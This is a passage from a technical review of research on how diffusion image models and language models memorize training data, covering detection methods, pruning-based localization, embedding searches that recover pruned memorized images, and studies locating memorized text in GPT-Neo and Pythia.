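Suppose the noise level is 0.1. In one version, the first two pixels always match each other and the last two always match each other, so the variation is spread evenly. In the other version, two pixels vary independently and two are fixed. With free directions of variance 1, the curvatures are:

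| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Sum | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation spread evenly | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 202 | 1.98 |
| Pixels 3 and 4 fixed | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 202 | 1.98 |

The dimension is the same, but particular pixels stand out only in the second row, as we would expect when a model copies part of an image and varies the rest. The first row also shows a weakness of curvature. Those pixels vary quite freely, and their curvature is high only because each one nearly determines its partner. In a Gaussian, a pixel's curvature is one divided by its variance given all the other pixels. Neighboring parts of a photograph usually predict one another well, so we should expect fairly high curvature even where nothing is memorized.

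A prompt can also fix pixels legitimately. If it asks for a black background, the background will be black every time. Kim and Lee therefore subtract a baseline that has fitted the training data more loosely. One such baseline is the same model without the prompt, which gives

$$\Delta h_i = h_i(x_t, c) - h_i(x_t),$$

where $h_i$ is the curvature at pixel $i$ and $c$ is the prompt. (In Stable Diffusion, the "pixels" are positions in the compressed image.) Computing every curvature exactly would be far too slow, so they estimate them with 16 random vectors, which adds about 0.4 seconds to a generation that takes 1.1 seconds.

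This difference leads back to the measure of Wen and colleagues. The score with the prompt minus the score without it is the gradient of $\log p(c\mid x_t)$, the log-probability that the image belongs to that prompt. By a standard identity in statistics,

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(s(x_t,c)-s(x_t)\right)_i^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_c\left[h_i(x_t,c)-h_i(x_t)\right],$$

where the average is over the prompts that could belong to the image. The squared gap at a pixel is therefore an estimate of the curvature that the prompt adds there. Adding it up over all pixels gives the square of Wen and colleagues' gap at that step, apart from a constant. The identity holds on average over prompts, whereas a detector sees only one. Kim and Lee argue that this matters less late in generation, when the nearly finished image largely determines which prompt it came from.

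The theoretically optimal denoiser helps show why the baseline matters. Near a training image at low noise, it would predict that image with or without the caption, so both the gap and the curvature difference would be almost zero. Real models show a large gap, presumably because they fit the memorized image closely with its caption but only loosely without it.

Kim and Lee's detection results support this view. They generated four images for each of 500 prompts memorized by Stable Diffusion v1.4. Raw curvature had an AUC of 0.861 and caught only 8% of memorized prompts at 1% false positives. Subtracting the curvature measured without the prompt raised the AUC to 0.997 and the detection rate to 98%. They then used v1.1, an earlier checkpoint, as the baseline and gave both models the same prompt. The squared gap between the two models' scores had an AUC of 0.998, so an unusually strong response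 to prompts can't be the whole explanation. However, the later training stages also used data filtered for attractiveness, so some of the difference between the checkpoints may be unrelated to memorization.

An earlier checkpoint can serve as a baseline even if it has already memorized the image. Stable Diffusion 2.0 memorizes some of the same images as 2.1, but subtracting 2.0's curvature from 2.1's still revealed the copied regions. Kim and Lee found a possible reason in a two-dimensional toy model, where 0.5% of 10,000 training points were near-duplicates of one outlier. The model was already generating that outlier after 20,000 updates, but the curvature there was still rising at 60,000, so memorization can evidently keep getting sharper well after a model starts producing copies.

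### Attention to the prompt

Other researchers look for unusual activations in the cross-attention layers. The text encoder adds a beginning token before the prompt, and an end token and padding after it. Each token's embedding can only use information from the tokens before it, so the beginning token contains no information about the prompt, while the end and padding tokens summarize all of it.

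*Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* reports that ordinary prompts give more than 80% of their attention to the empty beginning token, on average, and that this share rises as the image takes shape. Once the content is settled, the denoiser needs little from the text. With memorized prompts, a few "trigger" tokens keep much of the attention until the end. The paper measures how widely attention is spread with the entropy

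$$E_t = -\sum_i \bar a_i \log \bar a_i,$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the average share of attention that token $i$ receives at step $t$. If the beginning token gets 90% and two words get 5% each, the entropy is 0.39. If the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%, it is 1.09. Memorized prompts therefore have higher entropy in the late steps, even though their attention is concentrated on a few trigger words. At the first step the order is usually reversed, because an ordinary prompt draws on many different words while a memorized prompt needs only its triggers.

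The triggers depend on the type of copying. Prompts that reproduce their own training image rely more on the summary tokens, which are specific to the whole caption. Template prompts, and prompts that retrieve an image belonging to another caption, rely more on words they share with similar captions. This reliance on shared words fits cases where an online shop uses nearly the same caption for hundreds of products.

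To check that the triggers matter, the researchers blocked attention to tokens one at a time, starting with those that received the least. Ordinary images soon began to change. Memorized images hardly changed even with 60% of the tokens blocked. They changed quickly once more than 90% were blocked, so a handful of tokens is enough to produce the copy.

A detector based on late-step entropy reached an AUC above 0.999 on v1.4. A faster version, which uses only the fourth of the model's 16 cross-attention layers at the first step, reached 0.993. But ChatGPT wrote the 500 ordinary prompts, while the memorized prompts were web captions, which are often headlines or product names with stray formatting. Some of the difference in attention could come from this mismatch in style. Web captions that don't lead to copies would be a better comparison.

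### Finding the copied part of a picture

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, look at attention separately for each part of the image. At the last generation step, the end token usually receives almost no attention except from scattered points and fine edges. In memorized images it receives a lot, mainly from the regions that match the training image. These regions look bright on an attention map, which gives the pattern its name, "bright ending".

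The experiment used 16 generated images for each of 300 memorized and 300 ordinary prompts, 9,600 in total. Attention to the end token was close to zero for ordinary images, higher for images with a copied region, and highest for images copied in full. Computing the attention map requires no access to the training data.

Maps like this are useful because whole-image scores can miss partial copies. Chen and colleagues show pairs of images that contain the same copied region but fall on opposite sides of an SSCD threshold of 0.5, because the rest of the image varies. The gap Wen and colleagues measure is also smaller for partial copies than for complete ones, so it overlaps more with the values for ordinary images.

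Kim and Lee scored the bright-ending maps and their own against masks that Webster had made by finding the parts that stay the same across near-duplicate training images. The score is the overlap between the predicted region and the mask divided by the total area they cover together, so a perfect map scores 1.

| Method | Templates, v1.4 | All types, v1.4 | Templates, v2.1 | Templates and ordinary images, v2.1 |
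|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the whole image as copied | 0.560 | 0.522 | 0.649 | 0.325 |
| Raw curvature | 0.586 | 0.522 | 0.649 | 0.500 |
| Bright ending | 0.751 | 0.564 | 0.933 | 0.956 |
| Curvature minus curvature without the prompt | 0.899 | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.866 |

Raw curvature does hardly better than marking everything, as we would expect from the four-pixel example. On v1.4, the curvature difference is clearly better than bright ending, which often marks detailed areas that the model didn't copy. On v2.1, the two are nearly equal for templates, and bright ending does better when the test includes ordinary images. About 85% of the memorized prompts for v2.1 begin with "Shaw Floors", and they often produce plain floors, where bright ending is unlikely to mark the wrong areas. Every method used the threshold that worked best on the test images, so all these scores are somewhat optimistic.

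The curvature maps work only near the end of generation. In a separate run on v1.4 templates, the overlap was 0.920 at step 49 and 0.747 at step 40, and by step 20 the map was no better than marking the whole image. At higher noise levels, the noise limits how large the curvature can get, which hides the difference between copied and new regions. Kim and Lee say their method won't detect a memorized artistic style or a celebrity's face, because the variation in such images is spread over the whole picture.

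### Unstable generation

Memorized images sometimes come out visibly damaged. *Broken Memories* traces this to the default sampling procedure of early Stable Diffusion versions, which combines the latest prediction with the previous three and overshoots when the predictions change too abruptly. The researchers recorded how far the compressed image moved at each step, $\|z_t - z_{t+1}\|$, for a set of ordinary prompts, and took the mean plus or minus, for example, three standard deviations as the normal range. Memorized prompts repeatedly left this range, which ordinary prompts stay within almost by definition. With a simpler sampling procedure, the memorized images looked fine, but the step sizes were still abnormal.

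A detector based on these steps reached an AUC above 0.999 on v1.4, but this is probably not independent evidence. Each step is proportional to the guided prediction, so an unusually large step results mostly from the gap that Wen and colleagues measure, which guidance amplifies.

### Spiky activations

Zhang and colleagues' detector requires no prompt and tests for the spiky codes that their theorem predicts for memorized images. They add a little noise to a picture, run the denoiser with an empty prompt, and save the activations of one layer. They then take each unit's highest value across the picture and calculate the standard deviation across units. The code (1, 0, 0, 0) has a standard deviation of 0.43, while (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has the same length as a vector, has a standard deviation of 0. A high value therefore indicates a spiky code and probably a memorized image.

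The detectors were compared on three models: Stable Diffusion v1.4 with prompts from LAION, a transformer trained on part of ImageNet, and a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. The first two tests each used 500 memorized and 500 ordinary images, and the CIFAR-10 test used 100 of each. The table gives the AUC, followed by the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | Needs the prompt? | LAION | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
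|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikiness (Zhang and colleagues) | No | 0.987 / 0.961 | 0.995 / 0.912 | 0.998 / 0.984 |
| Prediction gap (Wen and colleagues) | Yes | 0.986 / 0.961 | – | – |
| Local dimension (Ross and colleagues) | No | 0.956 / 0.915 | 0.971 / 0.528 | 0.713 / 0.013 |

On LAION, spikiness and the prediction gap are effectively tied. With 500 images in each group, the sampling error of an AUC this high is roughly 0.004, several times the difference between their AUCs. Spikiness works without the prompt and takes half as long, about 0.07 seconds per image.

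The large difference on CIFAR-10 fits Ross and colleagues' own finding that simple images have low dimensions there. But Zhang and colleagues made this test easier than a real search. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they labeled images as memorized if their SSCD score was above 0.9 and as ordinary if it was below 0.5. They left out the images in between, where partial copies would often fall. The true positive rate on CIFAR-10 is also unstable because the test used only 100 ordinary images.

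Memorized pictures may also differ from ordinary ones in ways unrelated to training. Many are posters, logos or product shots, which might produce spiky activations in any model. A simple check would be to take the pictures that v1.4 memorized and run them through Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on fewer duplicates. If memorization causes the spikes, most of them should disappear there.

### Steering memorized images

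Zhang and colleagues also tested how memorized images respond to steering. They averaged the activations from 100 generated images in a chosen style, then added this average at varying strengths while Stable Diffusion v1.4 generated another picture. As they increased the strength, ordinary images took on the style gradually, while memorized images barely changed at first and then changed abruptly. The contrast also appeared when they steered only one layer.

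The evidence is only suggestive, because it consists of example images without a count of how many behaved this way. The behavior resembles what happens near an attractor. López Amado and colleagues found that the denoiser can restore a damaged memorized image to the original. If something similar happens during steering, a weak push would have no lasting effect and a strong one would produce an entirely different image.

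In Zhang and colleagues' small network, a spiky unit is where the model stores the photograph. This may not be true of Stable Diffusion, which has many layers, because a difference that arises in one layer affects all the layers after it. A unit that fires strongly might hold part of the image, cause later layers to produce the image, or respond to a pattern that earlier layers have already recovered. Attention is ambiguous in the same way, since a trigger word can cause a copy without containing any of the picture. Maps of copied regions show which part of the picture matches a training image, but the weights that produced that part could be anywhere in the network.

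## Switching parts off in image models: is a memorized image stored in one place?

Three groups have switched off parts of Stable Diffusion to see which ones it needs to copy training images. Each group studied a different kind of component and found that switching off a small set of those components stops most of the copying. Later work recovered most of the missing images from two of the altered models without changing any weights. Researchers therefore disagree about what the switched-off parts had been doing.

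### A few neurons in the value layers

Hintersdorf and colleagues designed NeMo to find the neurons responsible for each copied image in Stable Diffusion v1.4. It searches seven of the model's cross-attention value layers, which they chose after switching off whole layers for 100 memorized prompts. Switching off some of the layers that compute attention keys also reduced copying, but the pictures often stopped matching the prompt.

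NeMo has to test many combinations of neurons, so it uses a quick measure of copying. It runs the denoiser once on pure noise $x_T$ and calculates $\epsilon_\theta(x_T, e_p) - x_T$. With a memorized prompt, the results for ten samples of noise look much the same, because the same picture is already emerging. Hintersdorf and colleagues count the copying as stopped when the similarity between results falls below 0.428, which is one standard deviation above the average for 50,000 ordinary prompts.

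The search starts with neurons whose activations are unusual for the prompt. If a neuron has activation $a$, and its activations on ordinary prompts have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its score is

$$z = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

NeMo switches off neurons with scores above 5 or below -5, then lowers this cutoff by 0.25 at a time until the copying stops. As it lowers the cutoff, it also switches off the most active neurons in each layer. It then switches these candidates back on, first by layer and then one by one, and keeps in its final set only those that bring the copying back. This second stage cuts the median number of neurons from 26.5 to 4 for verbatim prompts and from 674.5 to 21 for template prompts.

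Switching off these neurons lowered the median SSCD score for verbatim prompts from 0.83 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80, so the effect is specific to the neurons NeMo found. For 28 prompts, switching off a single neuron was enough. Even switching off 750 neurons barely reduced the quality of ordinary images.

These neurons probably do not contain the photographs. A neuron in a value layer computes its activation from the text embedding alone. It produces one number for each of the prompt's 77 tokens, and these numbers stay the same throughout generation. Four neurons therefore pass on 308 numbers, while the compressed image has 16,384. Some neurons also affect several different pictures. Two neurons in the first value layer, one linked to pictures of people and the other to podcast covers, account for 17% of the verbatim prompts.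 They behave like shared switches, which fits Hintersdorf and colleagues' view that other parts of the network carry out the copying.

The researchers didn't find those other parts. When they switched off a random half of the neurons in individual convolutional layers, the memorized pictures still appeared, though often at lower quality. Either those layers don't store the images, or they store them redundantly enough that the images can still be produced without half the neurons.

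### Weights shared by many memorized images

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, looked at individual weights in the feed-forward layers, which process each position of the image separately after attention has mixed in the prompt. They adapted Wanda, a method for shrinking language models by deleting their least important weights, and used it to find and delete the most important ones. The score of the weight from input unit $j$ to output unit $i$ is

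$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\|H_j\|_2,$$

where $H_j$ lists the activations of unit $j$ over a set of memorized prompts. For each output unit, they take the top 1% of weights and set to zero those that score higher than they would with an empty prompt.

Chavhan and colleagues drew ten sets of ten prompts from the usual 500 and pruned a separate copy of Stable Diffusion v1.5 for each set. Every pruned model copied less on the prompts outside its set. Many of the same weights were selected for different sets, particularly in certain layers. They conclude that memorization occupies a small common "subspace" of the model.

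This is evidence that the pruned weights don't store each image separately. If they did, deleting the weights chosen using ten prompts should have little effect on the other 490. The pruning seems more likely to disrupt something that many memorized prompts rely on.

The scoring method also produces some of the overlap. The factor $|W_{ij}|$ is the same for every set of prompts, so large weights tend to rank highly whatever the images are. This factor cancels out of the comparison with the empty prompt, so that comparison only tests whether unit $j$ is more active with a prompt than without one. Running the same selection on ordinary captions would show how much of the overlap is due to memorization.

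In another test, Chavhan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a small collection in which 100 images appeared 50 times each. An extraction attack recovered 8 of the 100 before pruning and none afterwards. But the attack generates images from prompts, so it can miss one that is still in the weights if no prompt leads to it.

### Three attention heads in each layer

Each cross-attention layer contains several heads, which compute separate attention patterns in parallel. Detectors had already picked up unusual attention to memorized prompts, and Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, tested whether the most affected heads cause the copying. They compare a head's attention map with the prompt, $A^c$, to its map without the prompt, $A^u$:

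$$S = 1 - \frac{\langle A^c, A^u\rangle}{\|A^c\|\,\|A^u\|}.$$

A score of 0 means the prompt only scales the map or leaves it unchanged. With memorized prompts, a few heads in the first four layers had much higher scores than the rest.

In each of those layers, they weakened or switched off the three heads with the highest scores, the three with the lowest, or three at random. The top three had the largest effect on copying and the bottom three had almost none. The random heads had a moderate effect, probably because each layer of v1.4 has only eight heads, so a random three includes about one of the top three on average.

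Lian and colleagues then used a gentler intervention, which removes only the part of a head's output that lies along the difference between its outputs with and without the prompt. Applying it to the top three heads in the first four layers reduced the average SSCD score from 0.512 to 0.158. Applying it to the other twelve layers instead reduced the score to 0.218, but the pictures matched their prompts much less well. The early layers are therefore the best place to intervene, though later layers also contribute to the copying.

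Calling the twelve heads "a few" understates their share of the layers involved. They are 9% of the heads in the model, but more than a third of those in each layer involved. Because of that large share, chance alone would place about 38% of the neurons NeMo finds in the first four layers within the selected heads. The actual figure is 77%. This helps confirm roughly where the prompt takes effect, but both methods interfere with the prompt's influence on the image, which would stop the copying wherever the network stored the picture.

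Distinguishing the two possibilities requires an input other than the original caption, but Lian and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion v1.4, v2.0 and a fine-tuned model only with the captions of the memorized images. Their paper came out months after *Finding Dori* but doesn't cite it. Their test on the newer Stable Diffusion 3 adds little, because only 32 of the 500 prompts scored above 0.30, and the usual threshold is 0.7.

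### Recovering images after pruning

*Finding Dori* tests exactly this for NeMo and Wanda. The whole NeMo team are among its co-authors, so they are partly disputing their own earlier conclusion. Kowalczuk and colleagues keep the pruned model's weights fixed and adjust the text embedding $y$ until the model reproduces the training image:

$$y_{i+1} = y_i - \eta\,\nabla_{y_i}\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y_i)\right\|^2.$$

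This is the ordinary training objective, but it is used to update the input embedding instead of the weights. Here $x_t$ is a noisy version of the memorized image, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Each step uses new noise and a random noise level, so the embedding has to steer the model toward the image throughout generation and from any starting noise. The search usually starts from the original caption's embedding and runs for 50 steps. It needs the training image as its target, so it can test what a model retains but couldn't reveal an unknown picture.

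An image counts as reproduced if at least one of ten generations scores above 0.7. Before pruning, v1.4 reproduced 98% of the verbatim images from their captions. The v2.0 test used 32 images that the model clearly copied.

| Pruned model | Reproduced from the caption | Reproduced after the search |
|---|---|---|
| v1.4, NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| v1.4, Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| v2.0, NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| v2.0, Wanda | 0% | 53% |

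Repeating NeMo didn't help. Kowalczuk and colleagues took the embeddings that brought the images back, ran NeMo on those, switched off the additional neurons it found, and searched again for embeddings that worked. Each round blocked most or all of the embeddings it targeted, but even in the fifth round the search reproduced 99% of the images.

The small denoiser stores each image in its own columns, so deleting an image's columns would prevent any input from producing it. Neither pruning method comes close to this in Stable Diffusion, unless the search itself is reintroducing the images.

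### Could the search be supplying the image?

A text embedding has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, more than three times as many as the compressed image, so it could in principle describe a picture that the model never stored. Kowalczuk and colleagues confirmed this by running the search for 1,000 steps on 100 everyday photographs from COCO, and the model reproduced every one. The existence of an embedding that produces an image therefore does not prove that the model memorized the image.

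What matters is how easily the search finds it. On average, the COCO photographs passed the copying threshold only after about 500 steps, ten times the limit in the main experiment. Another set of tests used training images that the model hadn't memorized and recorded the share reproduced after different numbers of steps:

| Search steps | Memorized, after NeMo | Memorized, after Wanda | Not memorized, unpruned model |
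|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 73% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 79% | 18% | 0% |
| 25 | 94% | 49% | 0% |
| 50 | 99% | 73% | 2% |
| 100 | 100% | 86% | 8% |
| 150 | 99% | 91% | 25% |

(The main experiment gives 0% for the images that weren't memorized at 50 steps, and 72% for Wanda.)

For NeMo, the first step of this search changes each number in the embedding by about 0.1, when a typical number has a size of about 1. That small change alone raised the share of reproduced images from 20% to 73%, while none of the other images appeared even after 25 steps, so the reproduced images must already have been in the weights.

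The evidence against Wanda is weaker because many images returned only after 25 or more steps, when the search itself may be supplying some of the detail. That still can't explain a gap as large as 73% versus 2%. The comparison is imperfect because the last column comes from an unpruned model, but pruning would probably widen the gap by making unmemorized images harder to reproduce.

Two further controls support this reading. In the first, images that the model had generated from ordinary captions took about 200 steps to reproduce, so memorized images are easier to recover than other images the model can make. The second control limited the length of the embedding vector. Embeddings of ordinary prompts have lengths of around 250, and the shortest that Kowalczuk and colleagues could construct from real tokens was 220. When they kept the search below 220, memorized images could still be reproduced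 within 50 steps after pruning, but other images needed 10,000.

The results for templates are harder to interpret. When Kowalczuk and colleagues scored the foreground separately, the unpruned model matched the training image for 14% of template prompts. After pruning with NeMo and running the search, the model matched it for 35%. A search that only restored what pruning had hidden shouldn't exceed the original rate. The search probably steered the model toward one version of a template that it normally varies, such as a single carpet color.

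### Do scattered triggers rule out a location?

Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorization isn't local in the text embeddings, the activations or the weights. To test the embeddings, they searched for ones that reproduce a single memorized image, starting from 100 random points. All 100 runs reproduced the image, and the final embeddings were farther apart than the starting points.

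This shows that the image has many triggers, but the triggering mechanism could still be simple. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and the image appeared whenever the first was above 1. Searches from scattered starting points would raise the first number and leave the second unchanged, so the results would stay scattered even though a single number controls the image. With 59,136 numbers, there is far more room for variation that doesn't affect the image.

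The argument from activations has a similar weakness. With the starting noise held fixed, Kowalczuk and colleagues compared the activations that the 100 triggers produced at the first generation step. These differed about as much as the activations for 100 different memorized images. This is almost bound to happen in the value layers, which only apply a linear transformation to the embedding, so scattered embeddings usually give scattered activations. The feed-forward layers are a better test, and there the activations from triggers for one image were slightly more alike. Because the comparison covered only the first step, the activations may also converge later, as the same picture takes shape.

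Kowalczuk and colleagues' strongest evidence against localization comes from their results for weights. They ran NeMo and Wanda separately on each trigger and measured the overlap between the selected weights, which is the number two selections share divided by the number in either. If the methods were finding where an image is stored, different triggers for the same image should lead to much the same weights. For Wanda, the overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer, where the method finds most of its neurons, and above 0.8 in every other layer. However, two empty selections count as perfect agreement, and NeMo usually selects nothing in three of the seven layers.

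Two selections of equal size with an overlap of 0.6 share 75% of their weights, but prompts for entirely different images overlapped about as much. Chavhan and colleagues found the same kind of overlap between different images and took it as a sign that memorization has a common location. Together, the two results suggest that Wanda mostly selects weights that matter for many prompts, and that neither method can pick out the weights belonging to one photograph.

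### Pruning more, or retraining everything

Kowalczuk and colleagues used Wanda to test whether pruning more than 1% of the weights would be enough. They measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real photographs and is lower when the two are more alike. The unpruned model scores 14.4.

| Weights pruned in the feed-forward layers | Reproduced after the search | FID |
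|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 16.9 |
| 2% | 54% | 18.2 |
| 3% | 32% | 20.4 |
| 5% | 8% | 25.5 |
| 10% | 1% | 37.3 |

No amount of pruning removes the memorized images without damaging anything else. Pruning 10% badly damaged pictures generated from paraphrases of the memorized captions, so the pruned weights are also used for ordinary generation. Even the 1% in the last row doesn't prove that the images are gone, because a damaged network may be unable to generate any detailed picture from a prompt.

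Fine-tuning the whole model worked much better. Kowalczuk and colleagues first used a pruned model to generate substitute pictures that had the same subject as a memorized image but different details. They then repeatedly searched for embeddings that triggered the original and trained the model to produce a substitute from them. They also trained it on ordinary images to preserve quality. After five passes, the 50-step search reproduced only 2% of the memorized images, and the FID improved slightly to 13.6. On v2.0, the same procedure left 6% reproducible.

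They call this true removal, but the result depends on how thorough the search is. A 100-step search from random starting points recovered 29% of the memorized images from the fine-tuned v1.4, compared with 8% for images that the original model had never memorized (though those searches started from captions). When the fine-tuning used 100-step triggers, the 29% fell to 5%. So fine-tuning can make a memorized image about as hard to recover as any other, at least for this kind of search.

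Kowalczuk and colleagues also take the success of fine-tuning as evidence that memorization is spread throughout the model. This inference is weaker, because changing every weight removes an image whether it was stored everywhere or in some small part that nobody has identified. The experiment doesn't show which changes mattered.

### A local route to the image

The findings are easier to reconcile if we separate the image from the route by which a caption reaches it, because the route can be fairly local even if the image isn't. Both NeMo and the method of Lian and colleagues find small sets of components that the original caption depends on, and the random controls show that this dependence is real. The recovered images show that, at least after NeMo and Wanda, the model can still generate the image without that route.

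A control experiment by Kowalczuk and colleagues shows that memorized images can stay in the weights even when their captions no longer reproduce them. They fine-tuned v1.4 on ordinary images only, without trying to remove anything. The captions reproduced just 6% of the memorized images after ten passes but 55% after thirty, although the model had seen none of those images in the meantime. The embedding search reproduced 96–98% at every checkpoint from ten to thirty passes.

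A memorized image could still be stored in one part of the network. Kowalczuk and colleagues examined weight selections only in the layers that NeMo and Wanda prune, and they acknowledge that memorization might be more local in self-attention or convolutional layers. To locate an image there, researchers would have to find weights whose removal makes the image as hard to recover as one the model never memorized, while leaving similar images intact. So far, only fine-tuning the whole model has come close to that, and it doesn't reveal where the image was stored.

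## Locating memorized text in language models

Researchers who look for memorized text usually choose language models with public training data, so that they can compare a model's continuation of a passage with the original. Many use GPT-Neo or Pythia, two model families trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text and code. They usually count a passage as memorized if the model reproduces it exactly when picking the most probable token at each step. They then try to find the layers, heads or weights that produced the text. Some studies point to the first few layers and others to the last.

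### An early attention head drawn to rare words

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 12 layers and 125 million weights. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 passages from the Pile, and it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 passages. They compared these with 12,422 passages for which it got at most the first 10 tokens right.

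One study computed gradients for each passage, which measure how much the loss on the continuation would change if a weight changed slightly. It scored each component, such as the value matrix of one attention head, by the largest gradient among its weights. Memorized passages had smaller gradients overall than non-memorized ones, as expected for text the model already predicts well, but a larger share of their gradient was in the lower layers. Passages the model partly reproduced fell between the two groups.

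To check that these weights matter, Stoehr and colleagues trained the model to forget memorized passages by raising its loss on them while penalizing changes to its predictions on ordinary ones. Updating a random 0.1% of the weights didn't work, but updating only the 0.1% with the largest gradients removed more memorized text than updating all the weights and did less damage to other continuations.

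The gradients were especially large in one attention head in layer 1, which attends mostly to rare tokens such as "Washington" and "Subscribe". Its attention to a token correlated at −0.97 with the token's frequency. Rare words also seem to matter for recitation. In one passage, replacing "email" with a random token shortened the exact match by 45 tokens, although "email" came about 20 tokens before the continuation. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model might use a passage's rare words as a signature for looking up the rest.

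However, the researchers calculated the correlation over all kinds of passages, so the head apparently attends to rare words whether or not the model has memorized the text. Changing the head could therefore disrupt recitation even if it stores none of the text. Other components stood out when the researchers copied activations between a memorized passage and an altered version of it, so the methods' results didn't fully match.

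### Disabling attention in the last layers

In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) switched off attention one layer at a time in six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters. They replaced each layer's attention weights with the identity matrix, so each token received only its own value vector. Setting a layer's attention output to zero would have disturbed the later layers much more.

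Bypassing a single layer in the last quarter of the network often reduced recitation sharply, with little effect on tests of commonsense reasoning and school science. Bypassing an early layer also stopped recitation, but the model then did no better than chance on the tests and wrote incoherent text. Bypassing a single late layer had a weaker effect in larger models. When Menta and colleagues bypassed a whole quarter of the layers, exact recitation fell almost to zero whichever quarter they chose, but bypassing the last quarter did the least damage to other abilities.

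Recitation requires attention mechanisms throughout the network. The last layers stand out because the model can still do many other things without them. This makes them a useful target for preventing recitation, but it is weak evidence that they store the text.

Exact recitation is also fragile. If a damaged model still chose the right token 97% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete a 50-token passage correctly only 22% of the time. In a multiple-choice test, it only has to rank the right answer above a few others. This difference probably exaggerates the contrast between recitation and multiple-choice performance, but it can't explain the whole result, because the share of correct individual tokens also fell.

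Menta and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why early layers are harder to remove. Let $v$ be the last token's vector after a layer and $v'$ the same vector when attention is bypassed. If we approximate the feed-forward layer by a matrix $W$, then

$$\|v'-v\| \le (1+\|W\|)\,M\,(1-\alpha) + \text{approximation error},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of attention that the last token pays to itself and $M$ is the largest distance between its vector and an earlier token's. Bypassing therefore changes little if the token mostly attends to itself. A change in an early layer also passes through more layers, each of which can enlarge it. These are only upper limits, however, and a higher limit doesn't prove that the actual change is larger. The incoherent text is better evidence.

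### Did the model recall the passage or guess it?

The two groups may disagree because they studied different kinds of text. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, found that 54% of the samples in Stoehr and colleagues' dataset were code, which is often easy to continue from its opening. They argue that a model can reproduce such text without having stored much of it.

Dentan and colleagues studied passages for which Pythia, given 32 tokens, reproduces the next 32 exactly. They divided these passages into guessed and recalled. A passage counts as guessed if it follows a repeating or counting pattern, or if its continuation overlaps with its opening by at least 0.5 on one of two standard measures of shared wording. All other passages count as recalled. One guessed passage is a list of drawing commands that connect R23 to Y3, R24 to Y4 and so on. It has only two copies in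 the Pile, but a model can continue it by counting. One recalled passage is a news commentary about the Germanwings pilot, which has 783 copies and whose opening doesn't determine the next words.

Dentan and colleagues trained small image classifiers on the model's attention maps to see whether it processes guessed and recalled passages differently. They compared 54 ways of dividing up the passages and scored each by F1, which combines the share of a class that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct. When the passages were divided into guessed, recalled and non-memorized classes, the lowest F1 for any class was 89.0%. The lowest was 64.7% under an earlier scheme that also separated passages by their number of copies. That scheme's weakest class contained passages with at most five copies and no obvious template. The researchers conclude that memorization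 from a handful of copies may be an illusion, since such passages may be guessable or have many near-copies.

For guessed passages, the attention most informative to the classifiers was in the lower layers, where tokens in the continuation attend to matching material in the opening. For recalled passages, it was in the top layers, where each token attends to the few before it. This would fit both earlier results if Stoehr and colleagues' passages were mostly guessed and Menta and colleagues' were mostly recalled.

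A count of exact continuations can overstate how much text a model has stored. A passage of drawing commands adds as much to the count as a passage of news commentary, although the model may have learned only how to continue a numbered list. The count is therefore a safe lower bound on stored text only if it leaves out text the model could have generated without storing it.

The division into guessed and recalled text is rough. A continuation could repeat half of its opening and still contain a telephone number that the model must have stored. It would be better to test whether a similar model that was not trained on the passage continues it in the same way, but that requires control over the training data. The classifiers' accuracy is also less informative than it looks, because a classifier can partly succeed by recognizing repetition. Repetitive text produces diagonal stripes in attention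 maps whether or not the model has memorized it.

### Early layers without the code

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) excluded code and repetitive passages and still found that memorization in Pythia was strongest in the lower layers. This suggests that code does not explain the emphasis on early layers in Stoehr and colleagues' result.

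They simulated further training on a passage at many points in Pythia's training and calculated how each part of the update changed the loss on that passage. If $u$ is part of the update and $\Phi$ is the gradient of the loss, averaged over the course of the update, the change in loss is

$$-\|\Phi\|\,\|u\|\cos(\Phi,u).$$

The three factors are how sensitive the passage's loss is to the weights, how large the update is, and how closely the two align in direction. In the one-billion-weight Pythia model, a passage's alignment with its own update was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized passages with more than five copies, about 0.25 for memorized passages with fewer, and about 0.18 for ordinary text. Alignment was highest in the lower layers and came mainly from the feed-forward layers.

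So the type of text can't be the whole explanation. The methods also measure different things. Gradients show where changing the weights would affect a passage most, whereas bypassing attention shows which layers' attention the model can work without. Removing an early layer's attention disrupts nearly everything the model does, so Menta and colleagues couldn't have isolated memorized text there even if the early layers store it.

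Eichin and colleagues also found some evidence that language models really can memorize a passage from only a few copies. Training on other text tended to undo the model's memorization of heavily duplicated passages, which may be why those passages needed many repetitions, but on average it had little effect on rare passages. However, they studied only 32 passages of each kind, and near-copies elsewhere in the Pile might have reinforced some of the rare ones.

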